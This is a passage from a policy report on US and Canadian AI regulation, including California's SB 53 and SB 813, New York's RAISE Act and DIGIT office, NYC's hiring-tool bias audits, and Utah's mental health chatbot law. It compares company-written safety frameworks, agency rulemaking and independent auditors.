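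All four definitions could satisfy the three laws, because each describes how a company defines and assesses a threshold. An attorney general who thought a definition too lax would have no clause to cite unless the company had misled the public about it or failed to follow it.

### When a company withdraws a promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before any state required such a document. The policy committed the company to hold back training or release if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports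 on risk.

SB 53 had been in force for almost two months. If the promise to pause had been part of Anthropic's framework under that law, three rules would have applied:

- While the promise stood, breaking it could have cost Anthropic up to $1 million per violation.
- Anthropic could withdraw it at any time, without asking the state.
- Within 30 days of a material change, it would have had to publish the new framework and a justification.

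No state official would have had to find the justification convincing. The 30 days also start when the company makes the change, so it could weaken a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that only the published framework applies until the company replaces it, but the text doesn't settle the point.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The duty to comply applies only to the document that serves as a developer's framework under the law, so a developer can keep cautious commitments there and put more ambitious ones elsewhere. The ban on misleading statements covers both, because it applies to anything a developer states about how it manages catastrophic risk. However, a promise made honestly and later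 withdrawn is not a false statement.

None of the three laws requires a developer to stop, whatever its tests find. The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed that clause. A company now has a rule requiring it to pause only if it has written one itself.

### Who can accept a federal standard instead

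The federal equivalence clauses let a developer satisfy some of its state duties by following a federal standard. The three states differ in how they approve a federal standard for this purpose.

| State | Who approves | How | What the federal standard can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | It may adopt a regulation | Incident reports |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | It may adopt a regulation | Incident reports, but the state still gets copies |
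| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the attorney general | It must list qualifying standards on its website | Incident reports, the framework and audits |

Illinois will approve a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's own. That condition makes the Illinois clause the hardest of the three to use.

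The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is unclear about which state requirements a federal standard replaces. A developer that meets the standard counts as complying "with this Act" to that extent, which could be taken to include the sections on whistleblowers and state fees. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads the signed law as covering only the state requirements that correspond to the federal ones. That reading makes more sense, since the conditions for approval don't mention whistleblowers or fees.

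A federal guidance document can qualify under all three laws, so a voluntary text can become binding on a developer that declares it will follow that text. The developer can later withdraw its declaration and return to the state's rules. The agencies must also withdraw approval if the federal text no longer meets the conditions, which protects California and New York if a later administration weakens the federal reporting rules. Texas has no similar protection against a weaker edition of NIST's profile.

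In September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described approval as a future step in all three states. California's clause is the only one in force before 2027, and Congress has not enacted an incident-reporting requirement for frontier developers that California could recognize.

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026 calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Developers would presumably keep writing their own frameworks. State officials would lose the power to decide whether a federal rule was strict enough, and state legislatures could no longer tighten duties that proved too weak.

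### Evidence from pollution plans

Regulators used company-written plans long before AI. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named the method in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They classified regulation by whether the government steps in when a company plans, acts or produces results. A technology-based rule requires a company to use particular equipment or methods. A performance-based rule limits the result, such as the amount of pollution. Management-based regulation requires the company to study its own risks and write its own plan for reducing them.

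Coglianese and Lazer argue that making companies write their own rules works best when the companies differ so much that one method won't suit them all, and when the government has trouble measuring results. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. It meets the first less well, because only a handful of companies qualify as large frontier developers and they train broadly similar models. A regulator with enough expert staff could write specific rules for so few companies, but not for thousands of different factories.

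The best-known test of the method concerns toxic chemicals. Fourteen states had passed laws that required factories to examine how they used such chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), by the economist Lori Bennear, compares changes at plants in those states with changes at plants elsewhere. It follows about 31,000 manufacturing plants through the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants report the pounds of each listed chemical they release.

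Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases by roughly 30% more than the others and were more likely to take steps that prevented pollution at its source. The difference lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then disappeared.

Plants report their own releases, so some of the measured drop could reflect changes in reporting. States that passed such laws may also have put other pressure on polluters. The study follows the same plants over time, which controls for fixed differences between them but not for every difference in trend. Still, the study is large and examines real laws, and a 30% effect is considerable for laws that mainly required companies to plan.

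Bennear's data can't establish why the benefit faded. Factories may have made the cheapest cuts first, or the plans may have become paperwork once officials lost interest. If frontier frameworks follow the same course, the benefit will come early, while companies are still finding gaps in their own procedures. The required annual review may not prevent this, because the developer has to update its framework only "as appropriate".

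The pollution laws had two advantages over the AI laws. Planning could pay for itself, because a factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, whereas a safeguard that delays a model by three months costs the developer sales and may help a competitor. The Toxics Release Inventory also gave Bennear a common measure for every plant, but each AI developer sets its own scale of danger, so researchers repeating her study for SB 53 would have no equivalent of pounds released. However, frontier developers must follow the frameworks they write, while many of the pollution laws let factories decide whether to carry out their plans.

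In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat plants to write plans that identified where contamination could enter and how the plant would control it. The department also kept inspectors in the plants and limited the share of samples that could contain Salmonella, which for ground beef was 7.5%. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the department could not shut a plant down for exceeding the limit, because the Salmonella might have been in the meat when it arrived. Regulators could still inspect plants and test their products. California has no similar check on the frontier frameworks that AI companies write.

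### Who should set the bar

Critics object that a company judged by its own rules can choose easy ones. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to learn whether a company keeps even the rules it chose, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the same law against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. The score depends on the principles chosen, but the analysis also raises the question of whether laws centered on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

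Supporters answer that companies hold much of the technical expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that SB 53 trusts developers to design their own risk practices for this reason, and that government bodies can then verify their claims. It presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy, at a time when strict rules could lock in the wrong methods and waiting could leave the public exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who cowrote the Carnegie report, also co-led the California working group whose advice shaped SB 53, and he has since joined Anthropic.

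Expertise is a convincing reason to let companies choose their methods. OpenAI's staff are better placed than a legislative committee to choose a test of what their model knows about pathogens. But expertise is a much weaker reason to let companies set the acceptable level of danger, since knowing how a model behaves doesn't entitle a company to decide what risk other people should bear. The ten topics mix questions of method with questions of acceptable risk, and the developer answers both.

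Publication partly helps with the problem of weak rules. Anyone can now compare OpenAI's 2021 baseline with Google's scenarios, or ask xAI why it accepted 1 answer in 20. Before SB 53, a developer could avoid such questions by publishing nothing. But publication puts pressure on a company only if customers, investors or legislators care about the answers, and few people choose a chatbot based on its biological weapons threshold. Anthropic's readers could see exactly which promise it had dropped, but they had no power to restore it.

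SB 53's text supports the critics on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the chapter gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. Even the Carnegie paper recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether developers follow their frameworks, but not whether the thresholds are strict enough. New York's new office can adopt rules that require more reporting.

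Legislators could set a few minimum requirements and still let companies write their own frameworks. They could name the baseline year for measuring how much help a model adds, set a minimum time for outside testers to examine a new model, or require companies to publish a change that weakens a rule before it takes effect. Each requirement would need only a sentence or two of statute, and developers would still choose their own tests.

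## State and city agencies that write rules or test models

When legislators leave a minimum requirement out of a statute, they can let an agency add it later by regulation. An agency with the right staff can also test AI systems, which legislators and judges are not equipped to do. How much an agency does depends on the powers its statute gives it, its budget and whom it can hire.

### How an agency makes a rule

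Every American state has a statute that governs how agencies make rules, and the steps are similar. Staff publish a draft with their reasons, the statute that authorizes the rule and usually an estimate of its cost. Anyone may then comment, for at least 45 days in California and normally 60 in New York. Staff answer the comments, and they must invite comments again if they change the text substantially. The agency's head or board then adopts the final version. In California, a separate body, the Office of Administrative Law, must also approve it.

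Most of the lobbying happens at the comment stage. For example, technology and banking groups were among those that asked Colorado's attorney general to revisit his draft AI rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

People affected by a rule can ask a court to strike it down. Judges usually ask whether the agency had the power to make the rule, followed the required steps and had a rational basis for its choices. New York's courts also ask whether the agency made policy that belonged to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. Legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on such restrictions, and the council had decided for itself how to weigh health against business interests. The same court relied on *Boreali* in 2014 to strike down New York City's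 limit on the size of sugary drinks.

Writing technical rules also requires technical expertise. A lawyer can draft "the developer must test for bias", but someone has to choose the measure, the sample and the cutoff, and defend those choices against the industry's engineers. Colorado's legislature budgeted for less than half of one extra employee to do this work.

Testing frontier models is harder still, because the agency needs more than an ordinary account. Ordinary accounts have safeguards on, so if the model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester learns little about what the model can do without them. Measuring that requires a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide unless it has published the model's weights. The tester also needs that version before release if the result is to affect the decision.

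### New York's DIGIT office

New York's legislature assigned an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to carry out the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In January, Tech:NYC (2026), a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed her proposal for the office, saying it would give businesses "clear, consistent" rules.

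The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the act's text, lets DIGIT adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. It also lets DIGIT consider requiring more reports, such as further information after an incident or copies of developers' frontier AI frameworks. Developers must publish their frameworks, but they do not have to send DIGIT a copy unless DIGIT adopts a rule requiring it.

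A rule requiring each developer to publish the baseline it uses to measure a model's danger would fit this power well, but a rule setting the danger threshold itself would be much harder to defend under *Boreali*. In 2026 the legislature removed its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and a judge could see such a threshold as an attempt to restore the ban.

The office charges large frontier developers for its costs, much as the department already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. The act divides the costs in "pro rata shares" but does not specify what the shares depend on. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each, or 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. If the shares followed revenue, the largest companies would pay nearly everything. The act sets no cap, so DIGIT could hire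 specialists without competing for money in the state budget, though the few companies it bills will all press it about the size of its staff.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay their share to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if important details change. It covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. The act lists no items about the models themselves, but the office can ask for more on its form. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing. The attorney general handles the larger penalties, for violations such as breaking a framework or hiding an incident.

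On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, as the first full-time employee of New York's AI oversight office. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and the state planned more hires, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

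The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and registration is due by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and develop policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office, to lead the unit and was still hiring, according to Ward (2026) in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

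Gilman's background suits the first year's work of registering companies, receiving reports and checking whether documents are complete. Judging whether a developer's biological tests are any good takes different training. The act does not require the office to employ anyone with that training, and it gives the office no express power to examine a model.

### The Binghamton center

New York has put most of its scientific expertise outside the regulator. On November 10 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). The center's more than 80 scientists, who stay at their own universities, are to test the most advanced models independently and develop measurements and standards that policymakers can use, according to the local news site FingerLakes1.com (*New York launches AI safety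 research center at Binghamton University*, 2026). The interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research.

The state had announced the center in January, with $30 million from a group of donors and $25 million in capital funding from SUNY. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) names Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, as a donor. Secunda, who leads the donor group, also chairs the board of Empire AI, the $500 million public-private computing program that will supply the center's computing power. Bloomberg does not compete with the frontier developers, so the most obvious conflict of interest is absent, but the center will need steady public money to stay independent once the donations run out.

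At the state's request, the center will also work with DIGIT. The center's scientists would be well suited to review the frameworks that developers publish from January, because a compliance lawyer can check that a company described a test of weapons knowledge, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the test would catch a dangerous model. They could also advise DIGIT on which details a rule should make companies disclose.

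The center faces several obstacles to the testing Hochul described. The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the center models without safeguards or models before release, so its scientists will depend on agreements with the companies they test. The act also gives outside researchers no legal protection, although California's working group had recommended such protection. Empire AI's computers help most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the strongest models are closed and run only on computers that their developers control.

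Secrecy rules could also keep the center from seeing the most useful documents. DIGIT may share developers' summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models, but the act mentions only "other governmental entities" as recipients. SUNY may qualify, but Columbia and Cornell are private, and the act doesn't address whether their professors can read the summaries while working for the center.

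A second RAISE Act proposed in New York would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reported that Governor Hochul also planned to outline her own proposals.

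### New York City's bias audits

In 2021 New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

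The council required the audit to test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity but left the method to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces the city's sick leave law and licenses businesses such as debt collectors. The department proposed rules in September 2022, received more than 150 comments, published a new draft in December and adopted the final text in April 2023. It began enforcement that July.

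Under the rules, an auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. When a tool selects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Many tools give scores instead. For those, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each group's share by the highest share.

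Suppose a tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and 330 of the men and 170 of the women score above the median. The rates are 55% for men and 42.5% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 42.5/55, or 0.77. The employer publishes that figure and may keep using the tool, because the city set no minimum ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and 0.77 is below the federal four-fifths guideline.

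The first draft used a different formula, which compared the groups' average scores. It had a serious flaw, because a vendor could raise the ratio by adding points to everybody's score. If men averaged 60 points and women 40, the ratio would be 0.67. Adding 100 points to every score would raise it to 140/160, or 0.88, without changing the order of the candidates. The comment process led to the median formula, which prevents this because adding points to every score raises the median by the same amount.

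The median formula can also miss disparities among the highest scorers. An employer with 50 interview slots cares about the top 5% of scores, not the top half. If 40 of the 50 highest scorers were men and 10 were women, 6.7% of men and 2.5% of women would be selected, a ratio of 0.375, but the audit would still report 0.77. An official who knew how employers use such scores might have asked for the ratio at the employer's actual cutoff.

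The department also narrowed which tools the law covers. The council had included any tool that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgment. The department's rules cover a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight falls outside the law. So does one that officially treats the score as a minor factor, whatever its recruiters do in practice. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and do not have to tell the city what they decided.

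### What employers posted

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents as job seekers would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the city's definition didn't cover theirs. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, so the researchers called the result "null compliance". They argued that the law gives employers almost complete discretion over whether it applies to them. Employers also have a reason to read the definition narrowly, since a published ratio of 0.77 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer.

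In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city department relied on complaints to find violations, but it had received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's 311 help line, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

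Applicants were unlikely to fill the gap, because a person who never receives the notice has no reason to suspect that software scored them. But the difference between 1 and 17 has little to do with knowledge of machine learning, since much of what the law requires should be visible on an employer's website. The department could write a workable formula with help from commenters, but it then failed at ordinary inspection, which required staff time and a habit of checking employers without waiting for complaints. A fine of up to $500 for a first violation gave employers little reason to fear an inspection.

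### California's privacy agency cuts its draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency had advantages the city's department lacked. Voters created it in 2020 through a ballot measure, Proposition 24, which guaranteed it at least $10 million a year and required it to write rules on people's rights to learn about and opt out of automated decisions. Its first executive director, Ashkan Soltani, had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission.

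The agency's staff published a first draft in November 2023 and began the formal process a year later. The proposed rules would have required businesses to tell people before using automated technology for certain purposes, to explain its use on request and, in many cases, to let people opt out. The final version kept those rights but applied them in fewer situations.

| | Formal proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, approved September 2025 |
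|---|---|---|
| Tools | Those that replace human decisions or are a key factor in them | Those that replace human decisions, or nearly so |
| Decisions | Lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, jobs, health care, essential goods | Lending, housing, education, jobs, health care |
| Other uses | Profiling of workers, students and people in public places; behavioral advertising; training of some systems | None for these rights, though some still require a risk assessment |
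| Estimated first-year cost to business | $834 million | $143 million |

The cost figures cover only the automated-decision rules and are the agency's own estimates, which the news site CalMatters reported in May 2025. The agency also expected that about 90% of the businesses first covered would no longer have to comply, so most of the saving came from covering fewer businesses and uses. The first-year estimate for the whole package, which included cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, had been about $3.5 billion.

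The California Chamber of Commerce and technology companies had argued that the draft was too expensive and went beyond what voters had authorized. A group of state legislators made a similar complaint in February 2025, and Governor Newsom wrote to the agency in April to warn about unintended consequences. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, also thought the draft went too far. Labor, consumer and privacy groups asked the board to keep the broader version. In May the board directed staff to narrow the draft, and it adopted the final text in July.

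The legal objection had some force because Proposition 24 mentions automated decision-making and profiling but not training AI, so a court might have struck down the rules on training. The objection is a weaker explanation for dropping insurance, or tools that are a "key factor" in a human's decision. Those cuts look more like a response to cost and political pressure. The agency's guaranteed budget protected its staff's jobs, but the board could still cut their draft. The governor appoints two of the five board members, and elected officials or legislative leaders appoint the other three.

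Expertise is easier to see in the wording that survived in the final rules. A business avoids the duties if a human is involved in the decision, and the agency defined that involvement closely. The person must know how to interpret the tool's output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who clicks "approve" on every score would not count. But the business keeps the records of how its managers work, so an applicant would have trouble proving that a review was a formality.

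The agencies' definitions lead to different results for the same software. For example, an employer might give a résumé score 40% of the weight in hiring, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. A trained manager reviews everything and can depart from the total.

| | Score counts for 40% | Score counts for 30%, interview for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered, because the score outweighs every other factor | Not covered |
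| California privacy rules | Not covered, because a human is involved | Not covered |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The Colorado result depends on how the attorney general's rules explain "materially influence". Businesses must comply with California's automated-decision rules from January 1, 2027.

### Utah's study of mental health chatbots

Utah consulted its experts before the legislature wrote legal requirements. Its 2024 AI law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce, led by Zach Boyd, a mathematician from Brigham Young University. The office runs a "learning laboratory" that studies one subject at a time and recommends legislation. It can also sign agreements that reduce a company's legal risk while the company tests a product under conditions the office sets.

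The office chose mental health chatbots as its first subject. It consulted therapists, researchers and companies, and signed its first agreement with ElizaChat, a start-up making a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025 the governor signed HB 452, which requires suppliers of such chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human, bars them from selling users' identifiable health information or conversations, and limits advertising during conversations.

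HB 452 also gives a supplier a defense to some claims if it writes a policy, files it with the state and follows it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, how the supplier responds when a user is at risk of harm, and how it tests the product before release and regularly afterward. The tests should ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

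California's SB 243 requires only a "protocol" for similar dangers. Utah's comparison with a therapist at least defines what counts as safe enough, and the consultation with clinicians probably helped produce it. The standard is still hard to apply because HB 452 doesn't specify how to measure the risk of therapy, whose rate of harm is uncertain. The company runs the tests itself, and the office, which advised on the standard, does not check chatbots against it.

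Utah's approach also puts one small office in an awkward position, because its staff are supposed to attract AI companies to the state, negotiate with them over relief from the law and advise legislators on how to regulate them. Companies that sign agreements give the office information it could not otherwise get, but they also get more of its time than a patient would. The narrow subject probably kept that problem small, because therapists had professional reasons to insist on limits and could point to a licensing system. No profession would play that role in a study of hiring software.

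### Ontario's empty framework

Ontario's legislature left even more to later regulations when it passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act in November 2024. The act covers public bodies such as hospitals, universities, school boards and municipalities. It lets the government require them to tell the public when they use AI, adopt an accountability framework and manage risks. Which bodies must do so, for which systems and in what way would be set by regulation, as would technical standards. Parts of the act took effect in January 2025, but not the AI sections.

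The provincial cabinet and a minister hold these powers, rather than an independent agency. Ontario has no general law like the American ones that require officials to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them, although ministries often post proposals for comment. While the legislature was considering the bill, the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner criticized it for leaving basic protections to future regulations and for lacking independent oversight.

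The government did not need the act to control its own departments. Its Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, in force since December 2024, requires ministries and provincial agencies to assess the risks of AI systems and disclose their use. Civil servants wrote it and can revise it without a vote. Such a directive does not apply to municipal governments or hospitals. Until the cabinet writes the regulations, a hospital buying software to rank emergency patients can learn from the act which subjects future rules might cover, but not what it has to do.

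## Auditors and verification organizations

A state that doesn't want to inspect AI systems itself can rely on private auditors. This is fairly simple when someone else has already written the test. An accountant who audits a company's books compares them with published accounting rules, so another accountant should reach much the same result. New York City officials similarly wrote the formula that bias auditors must use for hiring software. Most AI laws contain no formula, so the auditor has to choose what to measure, and that choice can decide whether the company passes.

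### One tool, two results

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the example of COMPAS in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813, a bill on AI auditors. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk scores far more often than white defendants. The developer answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

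Both findings can be true of the same tool. Suppose it scores 100 people in each of two groups. Later, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People who never reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of those, people the tool labeled high risk | 20 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

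An auditor who checks how often the label proves correct will find no difference between the groups, while one who checks how often the tool mislabels harmless people will find a rate four times as high in group A. Engineers could make both measures equal across the groups, but if the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool still mislabels some harmless people, the tool would have to miss a larger share of the reoffenders in group A. A statute that only requires "reasonable care" against discrimination doesn't specify which measure the auditor should use.

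### Certification as a shield against lawsuits

SB 813 went through five main versions in about eighteen months, and the versions differed on who would choose the test. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced it in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists keep patients' records. He replaced the whole text in March.

The new text directed the attorney general to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications as safe. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not modify it. Applicants would also audit their own independence from the AI industry every year.

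Certification would have given developers an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Suppose a certified chatbot tells a user to combine two medicines and she ends up in the hospital. Under the March 2025 text, the developer could have escaped liability by showing that the chatbot held a private organization's certificate that day, even if the developer's staff had been careless.

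After a hearing in April, senators weakened the defense to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care, which the patient could have overcome with evidence that the court accepted. The amended bill also directed the attorney general to set minimum requirements for the plans and rules on conflicts of interest. The Senate's appropriations committee then held the bill for the rest of 2025.

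Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, had a stake in the result. In 2025, Senate Judiciary Committee staff described it as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the bill's abbreviation for the certifiers. In a later letter, quoted in a January 2026 Senate floor analysis, Fathom compared the bill's approach with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, a rating system for green buildings.

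Accounting is an imperfect comparison because FASB, which writes the accounting rules, doesn't audit companies. Accounting firms do that, and another body inspects the firms that audit public companies. Under SB 813, one private organization would have written the test, applied it and issued the certificate. LEED is a closer match because the group that writes the ratings has an affiliate that certifies buildings, but LEED certification doesn't protect a building's owner from liability if the roof collapses.

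### Two kinds of state commission

McNerney rewrote the bill in January 2026. The certifiers became independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, rather than the attorney general, would designate them. The new version also removed the protection in lawsuits. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives", and a company would indeed have had less reason to pay for a certificate.

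The commission in the January version would have chosen the verifiers but not written their tests. Each applicant had to propose a definition of an acceptable level of risk, ways to measure it and target levels for each measure. The commission could not modify the plan, and neither could the attorney general in the earlier version. Commission members could not work for an AI company or hold AI stocks directly, and they had to wait a year after leaving before they could work for an IVO. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

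In June, McNerney gave the commission the job of writing standards. By July it was to produce two kinds:

- a minimum compliance standard, for judging whether a system and the company's internal controls met state law;
- an advanced safety standard, for judging whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes".

Ordinary auditors could apply the minimum standard, while independent verification organizations (IVOs) would specialize in the advanced one. Outside experts could also submit draft advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

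The July text gave the commission the power to write standards and cut its membership from eight people to seven. It also dropped the January rules against working in the industry. One seat was reserved for a business with more than 100 workers that develops or uses AI, and one for a smaller AI business. The others went to an accountant, an academic, a civil society representative, a workers' representative and the attorney general.

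### What the governor signed

The commission stayed in the bill until August 24, a week before the session ended. The amended bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 37 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. Cost was probably one reason for the commission's removal. Staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, partly for experts to turn working groups' advice into standards.

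The signed text of SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 1, 2028, application requirements for independent verification organizations, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency, which oversees much of the state's internal administration, including its technology department, must consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature.

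Consumer groups, unions and civil society organizations are on a list of parties the agency consults "as appropriate", but the act does not reserve places for them in the working groups. The July version would have given them two of the commission's seven seats.

Applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency judges whether the applicant is competent, independent and able to identify suitable metrics. The act does not tell the agency to choose a single test or a pass mark. Two IVOs could therefore test the same hiring tool, each using a different measure from the COMPAS example, and both could keep their designation. The act also drops the January bill's requirement that applicants define an acceptable level of risk.

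| Version | Who approves the verifier | Who chooses the test | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | The private organization | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The private organization, within minimum requirements | Presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | State commission | The private organization | None stated |
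| July 2026 | State commission | The commission | Relevant, not conclusive |
| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The applicant proposes; the agency judges its competence | Relevant, not conclusive |

No company has to hire an IVO. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on January 1. The office also says the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel, which had argued for independent verification. The law does so only in part, because a developer can decline to have its model tested. The "new audit requirements" mentioned in Fox-Sowell (2026), *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, apply to auditors rather than developers.

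The injured chatbot user would now face an easier case. The developer could tell the jury about its audit, and she could argue that the audit missed the danger. The jury would weigh both. California courts already let juries hear about industry standards in negligence cases, so the clause probably changes little. The clause applies to an audit that followed "a standard identified under this chapter", a phrase the act never defines. The agency might identify a dozen documents while drafting its criteria, and a developer could argue that an audit under any of them qualifies.

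Two days after removing the commission, legislators changed what counts as an audit. Under the August 24 text, an audit checked whether a system met the minimum safety requirements of state law. Under the August 26 text, which became law, an audit checks the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply. An auditor can do this by reading the company's procedures and records, without testing the model. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, told legislators that IVOs would also assess the models themselves. That matches the act's description of an IVO's expertise, but the clause on lawsuits mentions only audits, so it is unclear whether a technical test of a model would count under that clause.

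### Which objections the final text met

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the commission version unless legislators amended it. It argued that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and scientific research to evaluate standards for all of them, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The final text removes the seven members, and working groups can include specialists from each field. But agency staff will still have to decide which advice to follow, and the act sets no qualifications for them.

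The Chamber also pointed out that the bill didn't specify how the commission would adopt its standards, and asked whether they would go through California's rulemaking process, with public notice, comments and court review. The committee's staff suggested adding working groups and tying the standards to that process, but legislators adopted only the working groups. Under the signed act, the agency must "develop" and "publish" its criteria, with no mention of rulemaking. State law generally treats a criterion that an agency applies to everyone as a regulation. Regulations must go through the formal process unless a statute exempts them, and SB 813 contains no exemption, so the agency will probably have to hold a comment period.

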